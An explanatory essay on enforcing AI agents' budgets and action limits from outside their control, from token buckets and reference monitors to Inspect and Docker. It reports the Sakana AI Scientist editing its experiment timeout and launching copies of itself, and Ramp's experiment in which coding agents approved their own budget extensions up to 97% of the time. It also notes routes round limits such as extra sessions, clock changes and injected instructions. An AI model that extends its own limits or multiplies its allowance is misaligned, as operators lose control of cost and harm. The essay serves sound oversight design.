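# Budgets and action limits enforced outside an AI system's control

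## What it means to enforce a budget from outside

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and takes a series of actions through tools, such as sending emails, running code, buying things or editing files. People who run agents often give them a budget, a fixed total of some resource that a task may use. The resource may be money, time, computing power, data, a number of actions, or tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes and by which providers bill its use. A budget is enforced from outside when something other than the agent counts what the agent uses and refuses further requests once the total is used up, and the agent cannot change the count or the total. Engineers built such limits long before AI agents existed, for programs on shared computers, network traffic and people guessing passwords, and much of their reasoning applies to agents.

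Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers complaints. It can email customers and refund any of them up to $40 at a time. The owner limits the agent to 100 refunds while it works through the day's queue. This limit involves four separate jobs. The owner sets the limit. A meter counts refunds as they happen. Something has to refuse refund 101, and it can do so only at a point that every refund request has to pass, called the enforcement point. Finally, somebody may raise the limit to 200 when the queue turns out to be long.

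In the safest arrangement, the owner sets and raises the limit, the payment service counts refunds and refuses any over the limit, and the agent can only request refunds. The same limit is much weaker in other arrangements. If the owner only writes "make no more than 100 refunds" into the agent's instructions, the model keeps the tally in its own working text, and only its own judgement can stop it from making the 101st. If the payment service counts exactly but only emails the owner when the tally reaches 80, it won't refuse refunds past 100. If the service counts and refuses but the agent has the administrator's password, the agent can raise or remove the limit when it reaches it.

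An action cap is a budget counted in actions of one kind, such as 100 refunds for this queue. A rate limit is a ceiling on use per unit of time, such as one refund a minute, whatever the total. Either can be a hard limit, at which the enforcement point refuses further use, or an alert threshold, at which someone gets a message while use continues. In ordinary speech "spending limit" covers both, so it is worth asking each time whether further use will be refused.

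Who may raise a limit is the hardest of the four things to establish, because one permission can be used to gain another. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem by asking whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could get at file X. An inspector has to check whether O'Hara has access to the file, then whether he can change the list of people who have access, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, the shop's agent may have no permission to edit its limit of 100 but still be able to edit the file that names the administrators, or to open a second merchant account with a fresh allowance.

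### The token bucket and the harm it bounds

The standard device for limiting a rate is the token bucket. Network engineers call its permits tokens, hence the name; the word "credits" avoids confusion with a language model's text tokens. The bucket has a capacity b and a refill rate r, and it works like this:

1. The bucket starts with b credits and never holds more than b.
2. New credits arrive at rate r, say one a minute. When the bucket is full, further credits are lost.
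3. When the agent requests an action, the meter looks for a credit. If it finds one, it removes the credit and the request goes through.
4. If the bucket is empty, the enforcement point refuses the request.

Different actions can use up different amounts of a budget. In the textbook version, *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a data packet of size S needs S credits. Likewise, a $30 payment could take 30 credits from a bucket in which each credit is worth a dollar.

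The guarantee comes from simple bookkeeping. Take any period of length T. At its start the bucket holds at most b credits, and during it at most rT more arrive. Every action removes one credit, and the balance cannot fall below zero. The agent can therefore take at most

b + rT

actions in the period. Wroclawski (1997), in *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service*, an internet standard for traffic that needs steady delivery, defines conforming traffic by this same rule and applies it "over all time periods". That phrase carries the strength of the bound. A sender gains nothing by choosing a clever moment to begin.

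A bound on actions also gives a bound on damage. If an agent goes wrong, each action does at most d of harm, and noticing and stopping the fault takes a time T, then total harm is at most (b + rT)d. Suppose the shop's agent has a bucket of 20 credits that refills at one a minute, refunds are at most $40, and the owner needs 30 minutes to notice and stop a fault. The worst case is 20 + 30 = 50 refunds, or $2,000. If the bucket is full when the fault begins, the agent can refund the first $800 within seconds, and up to $40 a minute after that.

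Cutting the response time to 15 minutes lowers the worst-case loss to $1,400, and halving the bucket to 10 credits instead lowers it to $1,600. If nobody checks for eight hours overnight, the original settings allow 500 refunds and a loss of $20,000. A rate limit therefore bounds the damage only if someone is sure to notice in time. An alert threshold helps because an early message shortens T. Setting r to zero turns the bucket into an action cap with a fixed total and removes T from the formula, so the harm cannot exceed b times d however long the fault runs. Operators can use a rate limit and a fixed total together.

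T is the full time from the first faulty action to the last one that gets through, including the delay before anyone looks, the time to decide, and the time the stop takes to work.

The number of buckets matters as much as their size. Wroclawski calculates what several data flows may send together by adding up their refill rates and, separately, their capacities. Ten agents with a bucket each can therefore make 500 refunds in the owner's half hour. If an agent can start copies of itself and each copy gets its own bucket, the agent controls the total even though it controls no single bucket. The solution is to set the limit per unit of something the agent cannot multiply. Let's Encrypt (2025), which issues free security certificates to websites, faced a similar problem with human users. It asked for no contact details or email verification, so it had little way to tell one heavy user from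 many light ones. It chose to limit certificates per registered domain, because domains are scarce and cost money.

The weakest term in the formula is often d, the harm a single action can do. A count treats all actions as interchangeable, but one email can send the whole customer list to a stranger, and one command can delete a database. If a single action can do unlimited harm, even a cap of one doesn't limit the damage. A count works for refunds only because the payment service also rejects any refund above $40. The network standard also sets a maximum packet size alongside the bucket, and a router treats a packet too large for the outgoing link as nonconforming regardless of what the bucket holds. The shop would need a similar limit on each of the agent's emails, such as a list of permitted recipients or a ban on attachments, before a count of emails meant much.

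A cap also can't reverse actions it has already allowed. When the enforcement point refuses the 51st refund, the first 50 have already gone out. A cap doesn't stop slow faults either. An agent that refunds the wrong customer once an hour will always have credits available, so it never reaches the limit.

Finally, the bucket only measures use, so the designer must separately decide what happens when it is empty. Wroclawski's standard requires routers to keep trying to forward excess traffic if they have spare capacity. That is sensible for data packets, but the harm bound on refunds holds only if the system refuses them when the bucket is empty.

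### Why an hourly count can admit double

Many services use a simpler method than a bucket. They count requests in a fixed window, such as a clock hour, refuse everything above the limit, and reset the counter when the next hour begins. With a limit of 60 refunds an hour, the agent can make 60 in the last seconds before eleven o'clock and 60 more in the first seconds after. Both hours are within the limit, but the shop has paid for 120 refunds in under a minute. The Apache APISIX project, which makes an open-source gateway for web traffic, calls this a well-known boundary problem. Appwrite, which sells back-end services to app developers, gives the example of a limit of 100 requests a minute that lets 200 through within a couple of seconds. It recommends keeping fixed windows as a coarse safety net, for instance against runaway scripts, where a burst at the boundary does no harm. They suit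 refunds less well because each refund costs the shop money.

A bucket can also let through double the hourly limit. One with a capacity of 60 and a refill of 60 an hour admits up to 120 actions in an hour, by the formula above. Its advantage is that capacity sets the largest sudden burst and refill rate sets the long-run pace, while a fixed window uses one number for both. The operator can therefore combine a small burst with a high long-run pace. The table compares the worst cases for the shop, at $40 a refund.

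| Limit on refunds | Within seconds | In any 30 minutes | In any 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, 20 credits, 1 a minute | 20 ($800) | 50 ($2,000) | 500 ($20,000) |
| Fixed window, 60 an hour | 120 ($4,800) | 120 ($4,800) | 540 ($21,600) |
| Action cap, 100 for the task | 100 ($4,000) | 100 ($4,000) | 100 ($4,000) |
| The bucket and the cap together | 20 ($800) | 50 ($2,000) | 100 ($4,000) |

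The bucket and the window allow nearly the same loss over a long night, but the window allows more than twice as much during the half hour in which a person might step in.

Fixed windows also hurt honest users. *Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA*, an engineer's 2015 essay, demonstrates this with GitHub's API, which then allowed 5,000 requests an hour. A buggy script can use up the whole allowance at once, and in the demonstration the account then had to wait 51 minutes. The wait could be far longer under the weekly windows that Let's Encrypt used. It moved to a scheduling algorithm from the mid-1990s that lets users earn requests back gradually.

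The essay also describes bucket designs that rely on a background process to adjust every bucket as time passes, so the limiter makes wrong decisions if that process stalls. The remedy is to store a time and calculate the balance from it at each request. This makes the limiter more robust, but it also makes enforcement depend on the clock. The essay discusses accidental clock drift between machines, which can lock users out. An agent could do worse, because a program that can set the meter's clock forward can fill its own bucket.

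Another fix is to use a sliding window. *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* (Desgats, 2017) describes the version that Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, built for its customers. If the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a source made 42 requests in the last full minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one, the limiter counts three quarters of the 42, because three quarters of that minute still falls within the past 60 seconds. The estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. This method assumes that the 42 requests were evenly spread. In a test on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the limiter wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of them. That is an excellent result for ordinary traffic, but it is an average over the requests tested, so it doesn't guarantee that the limit holds in the worst case.

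### Checking the total after a call, or before it

So far every action has had a known price, but much of what an agent buys can't be priced exactly in advance. A call to a language model, for example, costs more the longer its answer is, and nobody knows the length until the answer is complete.

The obvious method, which is to add each call's cost to a total after it runs and stop when the total passes the budget, allows overspending. Say the budget is $10, the agent has spent $9.90, and a single call can cost up to $3. The total is still below $10, so the next call goes ahead, and spending may end at $12.90. If the agent starts five calls at once, all five go ahead because the total is still $9.90, and the bill can reach $24.90. In general, the overshoot can approach the number of calls in progress times the most that one call can cost, so a program that launches many calls at once can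 far exceed its budget.

The alternative is reservation: the meter sets aside the most a call could cost before the call begins, and the enforcement point refuses the call if that amount does not fit. Suppose the agent has spent $6.50. A call reserves $3, which commits $9.50 in all. A second call, arriving while the first is running, would need another $3, so the enforcement point turns it away. The first call finishes and turns out to have cost 20 cents. Now comes settlement, in which the meter replaces the reservation with the actual cost and returns the remaining $2.80. Spending stands at $6.70, and the second call can try again and will fit. Since spent and reserved money together never exceed $10, and settlement can only lower that sum, the budget holds exactly, on condition that $3 really is the most a call can cost. (A gateway called Bounded Autonomy, treated further on, has a full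 protocol of this kind.)

Once spending passes $7 of a $10 budget, no call that reserves $3 can start, even if the typical call costs 20 cents, so up to $3 may go unused. Agents can reduce the unused amount by asking for shorter answers, which need smaller reservations. Checking the balance and reserving the money have to be one indivisible step, or two calls can both read a balance of $4 and both reserve $3.

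Large web services often choose the looser method. Desgats explains that Cloudflare's servers update the counters in the background so that no visitor has to wait. When a client's rate passes the threshold, the other servers in that data centre are notified to start blocking, but some requests above the limit get through before the notice arrives. Engineers at Databricks, a data-processing company, made a similar choice, according to ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks*. Their limiter allows a request by default and rejects it only if an earlier report gave a reason to. They had also considered checking only a sample of requests, but that works poorly when the limit is small.

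These are good decisions for web traffic, where one extra request does almost no harm and a delay on billions of requests does a great deal. But an agent issues few refunds, each one costs real money, and nobody will notice the extra fraction of a second it takes the meter to check the balance first.

### The reference monitor

A correct count and a prior check do little to limit an agent that can bypass or reprogram the enforcement point. Computer security has had a specification for a checkpoint that prevents both since *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel worried that a malicious user with a legitimate account would write programs to subvert the operating system from within. Barriers around the machine don't stop such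 a user, so the defence has to be in whatever controls the running of programs, and it has to confine each program to what an "external authority" has authorised.

The panel proposed a reference monitor, a checkpoint that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson sets three requirements for it. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the user can alter protects nothing. It must always be invoked, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same protection and scrutiny as the checkpoint. And it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that can be shown to be complete, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Attempts to break in cannot replace this analysis. Anderson observes that no known team of hired attackers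 had failed so far, and that if one did fail, the system's security would still be unknown.

The report applies these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write files, a program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor is counted as part of the reference monitor, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Several successful break-ins had also shown that the system was not tamper-proof.

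The same tests apply to the shop's refund limit. If the payment service's key sits in a file that the agent can read, the agent can call the service directly, and the checkpoint is not always invoked. If a maintenance script can issue refunds without a check, that script becomes part of the enforcement mechanism, and someone has to keep the agent from editing or running it. A budget has an advantage over most safeguards because the code that enforces it can be small. A counter, a comparison and a refusal take only a few lines. A checkpoint that had to judge whether each refund was wise would need something like another AI model, which nobody can test completely.

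Saltzer and Schroeder named the demand for constant checking "complete mediation": "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For a budget, this means that every use of the resource passes the enforcement point. The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, so a refund count that returns to zero whenever the agent crashes and restarts would violate it. It also requires a foolproof way to tell where each request comes from, or the meter will charge the wrong account. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of any design that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Databricks knowingly accepted that risk in its limiter, which acts on earlier reports.

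Another of their principles is to refuse by default. A mechanism that grants access only when there is a positive reason to do so will usually refuse requests when it breaks, and users will complain at once, whereas one that grants access unless there is a reason to deny it will allow requests when it breaks, and possibly nobody will notice. For the shop, this means that refunds should stop when the meter is unreachable. This rule is inconvenient on a busy day, and operators will be tempted to relax it.

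The same paper describes what may be the simplest case of a limit that the program it restricts must not be able to set. In an early method of keeping programs apart, the processor had a register that held the lowest memory address a program could use and a bound on how far past it the program could go. Hardware checked every memory reference against these two numbers and blocked any that fell outside the range. Saltzer and Schroeder note that this would give no protection if any running program could load any value into the register. The processor therefore also had a bit that was on only while the supervisor ran, and the hardware allowed changes to the register only when the bit was on. A user's program could turn the bit on only through an instruction that handed control to the supervisor at the same moment, so the program could not raise its own limit.

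### Why the agent should not raise its own limit

Unlike an ordinary program that needs more memory on a shared computer, an AI agent can give reasons for a bigger budget, and they may be good ones. An agent that handles customer complaints, for example, has read them and knows how many customers have a claim. Several arguments, some stronger than others, still count against letting the agent set its own budget.

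One reason to keep a limit outside the agent's control is that a single fault can cause both the overspending and the decision to raise the limit. Suppose the agent misreads an instruction and concludes that all 4,000 customers are due a refund, when the owner meant only the 40 whose parcels went missing. The misreading leads it to issue the excess refunds and also to believe sincerely that a limit of 100 is too low. If a fault occurs in one task out of a hundred, and an independent check fails one time in a hundred, both go wrong together in one task out of 10,000. When the same misreading drives both the spending and the decision about the limit, the figure is close to one in a hundred, so the limit adds almost no protection. The owner can also set a bad limit, but the agent's misreading will not be the cause.

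Incentives are a further reason to enforce a budget from outside. Developers commonly train and evaluate agents on whether they finish tasks. For such an agent, stopping at the limit counts as failure, while raising the limit lets it keep working toward success at someone else's expense. It could therefore have a reason to raise the limit without any ill will. A developer could reward thrift instead, but the limit would then hold only if that training had worked, and operators want a hard limit largely for cases where it hasn't. An experiment described below, in which coding agents approved their own spending, gives some evidence of how they behave in practice.

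The argument from manipulation seems the hardest to answer. The shop's agent reads emails from strangers, and a stranger can write text designed to pass for an instruction. Anyone who succeeds in steering the agent gains all its powers. If the limit is outside the agent's control, the intruder gets at most what remains of the budget, and the harm bound still holds because its derivation doesn't assume that the agent is honest. If the agent can change b and r, the intruder can too, and there is no longer any bound. Such an intruder is Anderson's malicious user, an adversary who works through legitimate access. Wroclawski's standard similarly requires that routers not assume senders have kept their own traffic within limits, and that each router independently protect other senders' service. This doesn't imply that senders are at fault, since the standard also tells routers not to treat excess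 traffic as a sign of error.

Outside limits also make a system easier to audit. An insurer or regulator can work out the most that the shop could lose in half an hour by reading four numbers and inspecting a short piece of code. They don't need to understand the model, and the answer stays the same if the shop replaces it. If the agent can change the numbers, the auditor has to predict what the agent will decide in situations that nobody has yet seen. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for designs that do not depend on secrecy partly so that many reviewers could examine them, and so that a sceptical user could check the system before relying on it. An outside limit allows that kind of check, which is not yet possible for an agent's restraint.

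An agent's own restraint is still useful. An instruction to stay under 100 refunds will prevent many ordinary errors, and an agent that plans around its budget will waste less of it. Saltzer and Schroeder called such measures mistake-prevention features. They left them out of their definition of protection and thought it wrong to claim that a system with only these features was secure.

The serious objection to outside limits is that they stop good work. The owner who picked 100 may have guessed wrong, and then honest customers wait. To address this, the agent can be allowed to ask for more, with someone else deciding. Under Wroclawski's rules for network reservations, a request to lower a reservation should never be refused, while a request to raise one goes through the whole admission test again as if it were new. An agent could likewise be free to tighten its own budget but have to apply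 for a larger one. For large increases, the shop could require approval from two people, so that deceiving one is not enough. It cannot leave the decision to an employee who approves every request without reading it, because the agent would then in effect be raising its own limit.

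## The AI Scientist: a time limit in code the system could edit

In August 2024 Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, announced the AI Scientist, a system that carried out machine-learning research from idea to paper. Its developers had given each experiment a time limit. When experiments ran over, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit. People have since argued about what that shows, and much of the argument depends on which file contained the limit.

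*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ran experiments and wrote papers about them. The researchers supplied a template, a small working experiment such as training a tiny language model on Shakespeare. A language model proposed research ideas, and Aider, an open-source coding assistant that also runs on a language model, rewrote the template's code to test them. A surrounding program, here called the runner, ran the code and returned the results to Aider, which planned the next experiment, up to five for each idea. If the code crashed or took too long, the runner sent Aider the error, and Aider could change the code and try again up to four times. The language model then wrote up the results as a paper. Each paper cost less than $15 to produce, and the system could produce hundreds in a week.

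Aider therefore received a time-out in the same form as a crash, as a fault to repair.

Lu and colleagues report three ways in which the system used more resources than they had intended. In one run, it added code to the experiment file that launched the same file again, and Python processes multiplied until a person had to step in. In another, it saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model in training, after every update, using nearly a terabyte of storage. More than once, when experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes that two of the original researchers helped to write, reports that one such edit changed the limit from two hours to four.

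Only the third event involved a reported limit. A time limit does little to prevent the other two, because a program can fill a disk or start hundreds of copies of itself well within two hours. Operating systems can cap processes and storage directly, and a later section explains how.

Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the setup had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that little confined the code the system wrote. They recommended running the system in a container, with restricted internet access and a limit on storage. Dharna and colleagues describe the same setup as a "controlled sandbox". The 2024 description is probably more reliable, since it dates from the time of the events and explains how they could happen.

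Letting the system edit the code also had a benefit. The researchers had forgotten to create a results folder in one template, and in every run that produced a paper from it, the system found and fixed the error. Locking every file would prevent such repairs, so it matters which files have to be locked.

### Which time limit the system edited

Sakana AI wrote in its announcement that the system "simply tried to modify its own code to extend the timeout period". Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* reprinted the opening of a report by the technology site Ars Technica, in which the system "began unexpectedly modifying its own code". NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), a digest from an American standards body for publishers and libraries, reprinted the same opening, but with the system "attempting to modify its own experiment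 code". Ars Technica may have revised its story between the two reprints, and the added word "experiment" changes the meaning a good deal.

"Its own code" could mean the runner, the program that made the AI Scientist work and decided how long an experiment might last. Changing that would resemble an employee altering the payroll system. It could also mean the experiment file, which the system had the job of rewriting. One reader compared Sakana AI's screenshot of the edit with the code that the company released, and made a detailed case that it was the experiment file:

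- The edit in the screenshot is to a file called experiment.py. In the README file that accompanies the code of *The AI Scientist*, the developers describe this as the main script, where the core content is.
- The edited lines compare the current time with the time at which the experiment started. The released runner enforces its limit by a different method, in a separate file that Aider does not edit.
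- The released templates record a start time under the same variable name but contain no time limit. The screenshot therefore probably shows an earlier version.
- Nothing in the released instructions to the model mentions the time limit or forbids changing it.

The 2024 paper fits this reading. Lu and colleagues link the "unexpected outcomes" to the system's freedom to edit the template files, and they place the code that relaunched itself "in the experiment file". Dharna and colleagues describe changes to the system's "own execution scripts", which sounds more like the runner, but they also place the relaunching command in the experiment script. The experiment file is therefore the more likely answer, but this can't be confirmed from the release because it doesn't include the exact code in the screenshot.

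It is also unclear which limit ended the run. The error in the screenshot reported a time-out after 7,200 seconds, or two hours. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, gives the same figure as the limit on each experiment in the template-based system. The runner may have stopped the experiment from outside, and the model may then have edited a number in the only file it could reach. If so, the edit would have gained it no time.

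### What the edit shows about limits, and about intent

Suppose first that the limit was in the experiment file. The researchers had chosen two hours, but the code that checked the elapsed time and stopped the run was in the file Aider was rewriting. Aider could have raised the limit by changing a number, or removed it by accident by leaving out a necessary line when rewriting the training loop. Such a limit fails Anderson's requirement that a checkpoint be tamper-proof, whether the program edits it to evade the limit, by mistake or while tidying the code.

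If the limit had been in the runner and Aider could not edit the runner, the same edit, made for the same reason, would have left the limit at two hours. The two outcomes differ only because of where the limit was, so the argument for moving limits out of an agent's reach doesn't depend on knowing what the system was trying to do.

The edit is much weaker evidence about the system's intent. Sakana AI presented it as something the system occasionally does to increase its chance of success, and Lu and colleagues wrote of "bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints". Jimmy Koppel, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, thought this gave the system too much credit. He pointed out that Aider works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix, so a model shown a time-out will naturally suggest removing the time limit.

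The model's own explanation supports Koppel. The model wrote that the run had timed out and proposed to "increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts". It hid nothing and broke no rule in the released instructions. The relaunching script also has an ordinary explanation. According to the instructions, a certain command would run after each change, and the change had to use that command's format. A model could easily take this as a request to write code that runs the command, and its stated reason was that the next experiment would then start automatically.

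Some people reply that motive hardly matters, because a human-made barrier gave way in either case. That is right about the barrier. It is less convincing as a prediction, because the two explanations imply different things about the next system. If the model misunderstood its task, one sentence telling it that the limit is fixed should mostly solve the problem. If it wanted more time and would take any route to get it, the sentence would help less, and a more capable model would look for other routes. Lu and colleagues did not run that comparison. They also give no rate for the time-limit edits, only "in some cases", so the episode can't show how common the behaviour was. (The experiment in the next section comes closer, since it also looked at how a stated time limit changes what an agent does.)

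Even a limit in the runner covers only what it is attached to. If each attempt at an experiment can run for two hours, an idea with five experiments, each allowed a first attempt and four retries, can take up to 50 hours. A developer who wants to spend no more than ten hours on an idea needs a second limit for the idea as a whole. Similarly, a timer that stops only the first process can leave the self-launching script's copies running.

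### Clock time and working time in Inspect

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, enforces limits in the program surrounding the model. The person who designs a test sets them in the test's definition or on the command line. Inspect tracks usage while the test runs and ends any attempt that reaches a limit. The attempt still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect". The institute's *Setting Limits* covers limits on clock time, working time, messages in the conversation, tokens, money, and turns, where a turn is one answer from the model. Its examples allow 30 messages, about 500,000 tokens, $2 or 300 turns.

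Clock time is the total time elapsed. Working time is clock time minus the time an attempt spends waiting, which in Inspect includes queuing for a connection to the model, retrying after the provider rejects a request, and waiting for a person to approve an action or answer a question. An agent has no control over most of these delays, but a clock limit still counts them. If a busy provider rejects half the requests in the afternoon, a model tested then would look worse under a clock limit than the same model tested at night.

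One of UK AISI's examples sets a working limit of 10 minutes and a clock limit of 30. An attempt under those limits might go like this:

| What happens | Clock time so far | Working time so far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works for 4 minutes | 4 min | 4 min |
| It waits 20 minutes for a person to approve a command | 24 min | 4 min |
| The command runs for 3 minutes | 27 min | 7 min |
| The provider turns requests away for 2 minutes | 29 min | 7 min |
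| The agent works for 1 minute | 30 min | 8 min |

The clock limit ends the attempt with two minutes of working time left. With a clock limit of 15 minutes and no working limit, the attempt would have ended after four minutes of work, while the person was still deciding.

A working-time limit keeps the test fair to the agent, but working time can understate how much computing the agent uses, because Inspect does not count background processes that continue in the sandbox while the agent waits. If the agent in the table starts a training job in the background just before it asks for approval, the job gets 20 minutes of computing that the working-time meter does not record. UK AISI acknowledges that an attempt can run much longer than its working limit and advises always setting a clock limit as well, which protects whoever pays for the machine.

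Inspect also differs from the AI Scientist's experiment file in who can switch off a meter. A developer can mark a stretch of code as waiting, which stops the working-time meter. Only code in the process that runs the test can do this, so agent code inside the sandbox cannot. The limit therefore depends on the sandbox, because an agent that escaped into that process could stop the meter too.

Inspect checks token and cost limits when the agent calls the model but does not reserve any of the budget beforehand, so a long answer can exceed the limits. A separate setting caps the length of a single answer, which restricts the excess.

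### Docker's budgets, and what a new session does to them

Docker, a company best known for software that packages programs into containers, offers similar limits to people who run agents for everyday work. Docker's *Budget* explains that users can set a maximum cost, number of tokens, working time, or any combination of these in a configuration file, and that no limit applies by default.

Docker's time limit adds up the duration of the agents' turns and excludes the time between them. Its documentation explains why with the example of a user who leaves the program open during a ten-minute coffee break. If a two-minute limit counted clock time, the next message would trip it before the agent had done anything.

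Several agents can share one budget, so starting more agents does not multiply the allowance as it did with the shop's separate buckets. Docker calls this the whole reason for having budgets.

The program checks the totals between turns, so a run can exceed Docker's limits too, and Docker advises users to leave some headroom. In its sample message, a run has stopped after using $0.0312 of a $0.0300 budget, 4% over. A run that reaches its budget stops for good, and the user has to edit the configuration file to raise the limit. This leaves the decision to the user only if the agent can't write to that file. Docker's example of an unattended job gives the agent a shell, a tool for running commands on the computer. If that shell could write to the configuration file, the agent could change the limit for the next run.

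Docker's cost limit also doesn't count models for which Docker has no price, such as one on a private server. They add nothing to the total, so the run goes on spending and the user gets a warning. Inspect will not start a test with a cost limit unless it has prices for all the models in the test. Inspect's choice is better under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing by default, though it may annoy a user who only wanted to try out a local model.

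A budget in Docker covers all the messages in one session, and a new session starts again from zero. If a user sets a limit of 50 cents and a script opens a new session each time the last one stops, 20 sessions can spend $10 while each stays within its budget, apart from small overshoots. Docker does not specify whether closing the program and resuming the same session also resets the count, so a user who depends on the limit should test that case. The larger risk is an agent that can start sessions itself, because it can renew its own budget without editing the configuration file. Preventing this requires a limit across all sessions, such as a spending cap on the account that pays for the model.

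### The AI Scientist since 2024

If the edited limit was in the experiment file, Sakana AI had fixed the main weakness by the time it released the code, because the runner now keeps the time limit in a separate file. Users are still responsible for confining the software in other ways. In the README for *The AI Scientist*, Sakana AI warns that the software executes code written by a language model, which may start processes or use dangerous packages, and asks users to run it in a container and restrict its web access. The included container image is a community contribution.

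Sakana AI published the report and code for a second version in April 2025, according to its *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). This version writes its experiments from scratch, without a template. According to Lu and colleagues' *Nature* paper of March 2026, each experiment can run for at most one hour, half the earlier limit, and the last two of the four research stages end when their computing budget runs out. When Sakana AI announced the *Nature* paper, it listed underdeveloped ideas, weak rigour and invented citations among the system's limitations, but did not mention the time-limit edits.

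In the most recent account, by Dharna and colleagues in August 2026, the developers still describe the edits as "sneaky" and do not address the argument over which file held the limit. They consider such attempts easy to spot and patch given what agents could do at the time, and they ask how oversight could keep up with a more devious agent.

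## An experiment that let coding agents approve their own spending

Sakana AI did not intend to let the AI Scientist extend its own time limit. In 2026 Ramp, a company that sells software for controlling business spending, ran an experiment in which it openly let agents extend their own limits. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, by Shaiyon Hariri, reports the results.

The main agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, running in a deliberately minimal program that gave it only a command line. Its tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which collects real bugs in open-source software along with tests that check whether a proposed fix works. Each task began with a budget of 50,000 tokens. Once the agent had used them, someone had to approve more or the run stopped with the task incomplete. An approved run could continue until it finished, so a single approval in effect removed the limit.

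### A counter, a penalty and a way to ask

Ramp first put a live counter in the agent's prompt. A typical reading showed 11,431 of 50,000 tokens used and 38,569 left, with a warning that exceeding the budget would stop the run and fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages that Ramp collected from several families of models, the agents never mentioned the budget. They solved about as many tasks as before, in about as many turns and at about the same cost.

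Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as it spent more tokens, but this made no visible difference. Next, Ramp gave the agent a tool called request_more_budget, which the agent never used in over 5,000 turns.

The unused tool is the more surprising result, because an agent that is trying to finish a task and can see its budget running out has an obvious reason to ask for more. These agents neither saved tokens nor sought extra ones, and kept working until something outside stopped them. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who expects agents to take resources whenever they can, but it also means that the counter did not limit spending. Ramp suggests, as one plausible explanation, that training has never rewarded models for frugality, so they have not learned what a token costs. It did not test this.

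### What the agent did when it had to choose

Since the agent ignored the budget, Ramp made it choose at 50,000 tokens between extending its own budget and ending its work. In one version, calling the decision tool approved the extension by default, and the agent had to add the word "deny" to stop. It approved its own extension 97% of the time. In the other version, the prompt listed the two options neutrally, and approval fell to 79%.

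The limit therefore stopped about 3% of runs under the first wording and 21% under the second. This 18-percentage-point difference is evidence against leaving the decision with the agent, because the wording of the question has no bearing on whether a half-finished patch is worth more money. Ramp also found that the agent's reasons reflected the framing of the prompt more than the state of the code.

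Ramp gives two explanations for the high rates. Models tend to judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier work, and an agent told to fix a bug has no incentive to abandon the task. The second, a familiar incentive problem, may be enough to explain the rates by itself.

However, a high approval rate doesn't prove the agent judged badly. Suppose a working fix is worth $40 to the owner and finishing the run costs $2. Spending more is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 5%, so approving 97% of requests might be the right policy. Ramp does not report how many of the self-approved runs succeeded. The result is still evidence against using self-approval as a limit, because an owner who chose 50,000 tokens to cap the bill would have had almost no cap.

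### A second model as the approver

Ramp's next design froze the agent at the limit and gave the decision to a separate model, the controller. The controller received the task, the tokens used, the files changed, the tests run and the commands executed, but not the agent's own assessment of its progress.

The controller also had an explicit scoring rule. Let p be the probability that the agent will succeed if it gets more budget. Approval earns 1 point if the agent succeeds and nothing if it fails, so on average it earns p. Denial earns half a point either way. The controller should therefore approve exactly when

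p > 1/2.

To test this, Ramp assembled 100 runs that had reached the limit. Half would succeed with more budget and half would fail. A controller that always approves, always denies or decides at random would get about half of the decisions right, so a higher score requires some use of the evidence. Six models acted as the controller, and Ramp varied the information they received. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

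| Controller | Runs that would succeed | Runs that would fail | All runs | All runs, after bad advice | All runs, after good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 62 | 50 | 56 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 40 | 49 | 20 | 84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70 | 60 | 65 | 20 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 48 | 54 | 18 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 52 | 55 | 52 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72 | 62 | 67 | 34 | 90 |

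In the first three columns of figures, the controllers had only the snapshot of the work, and their overall accuracy ranged from 49% to 67%. Random guessing on 100 cases usually scores between 40% and 60%, so only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than chance. Ramp reaches the same conclusion.

The gain was modest even for the best model. Under the scoring rule, a perfect controller would earn 75 points on the set. Denying every request, which needs no model and enforces the budget exactly, would earn 50. Opus 4.7's decisions come to 58.5 points and GPT-5.4's to 49.5, slightly worse than denying every request.

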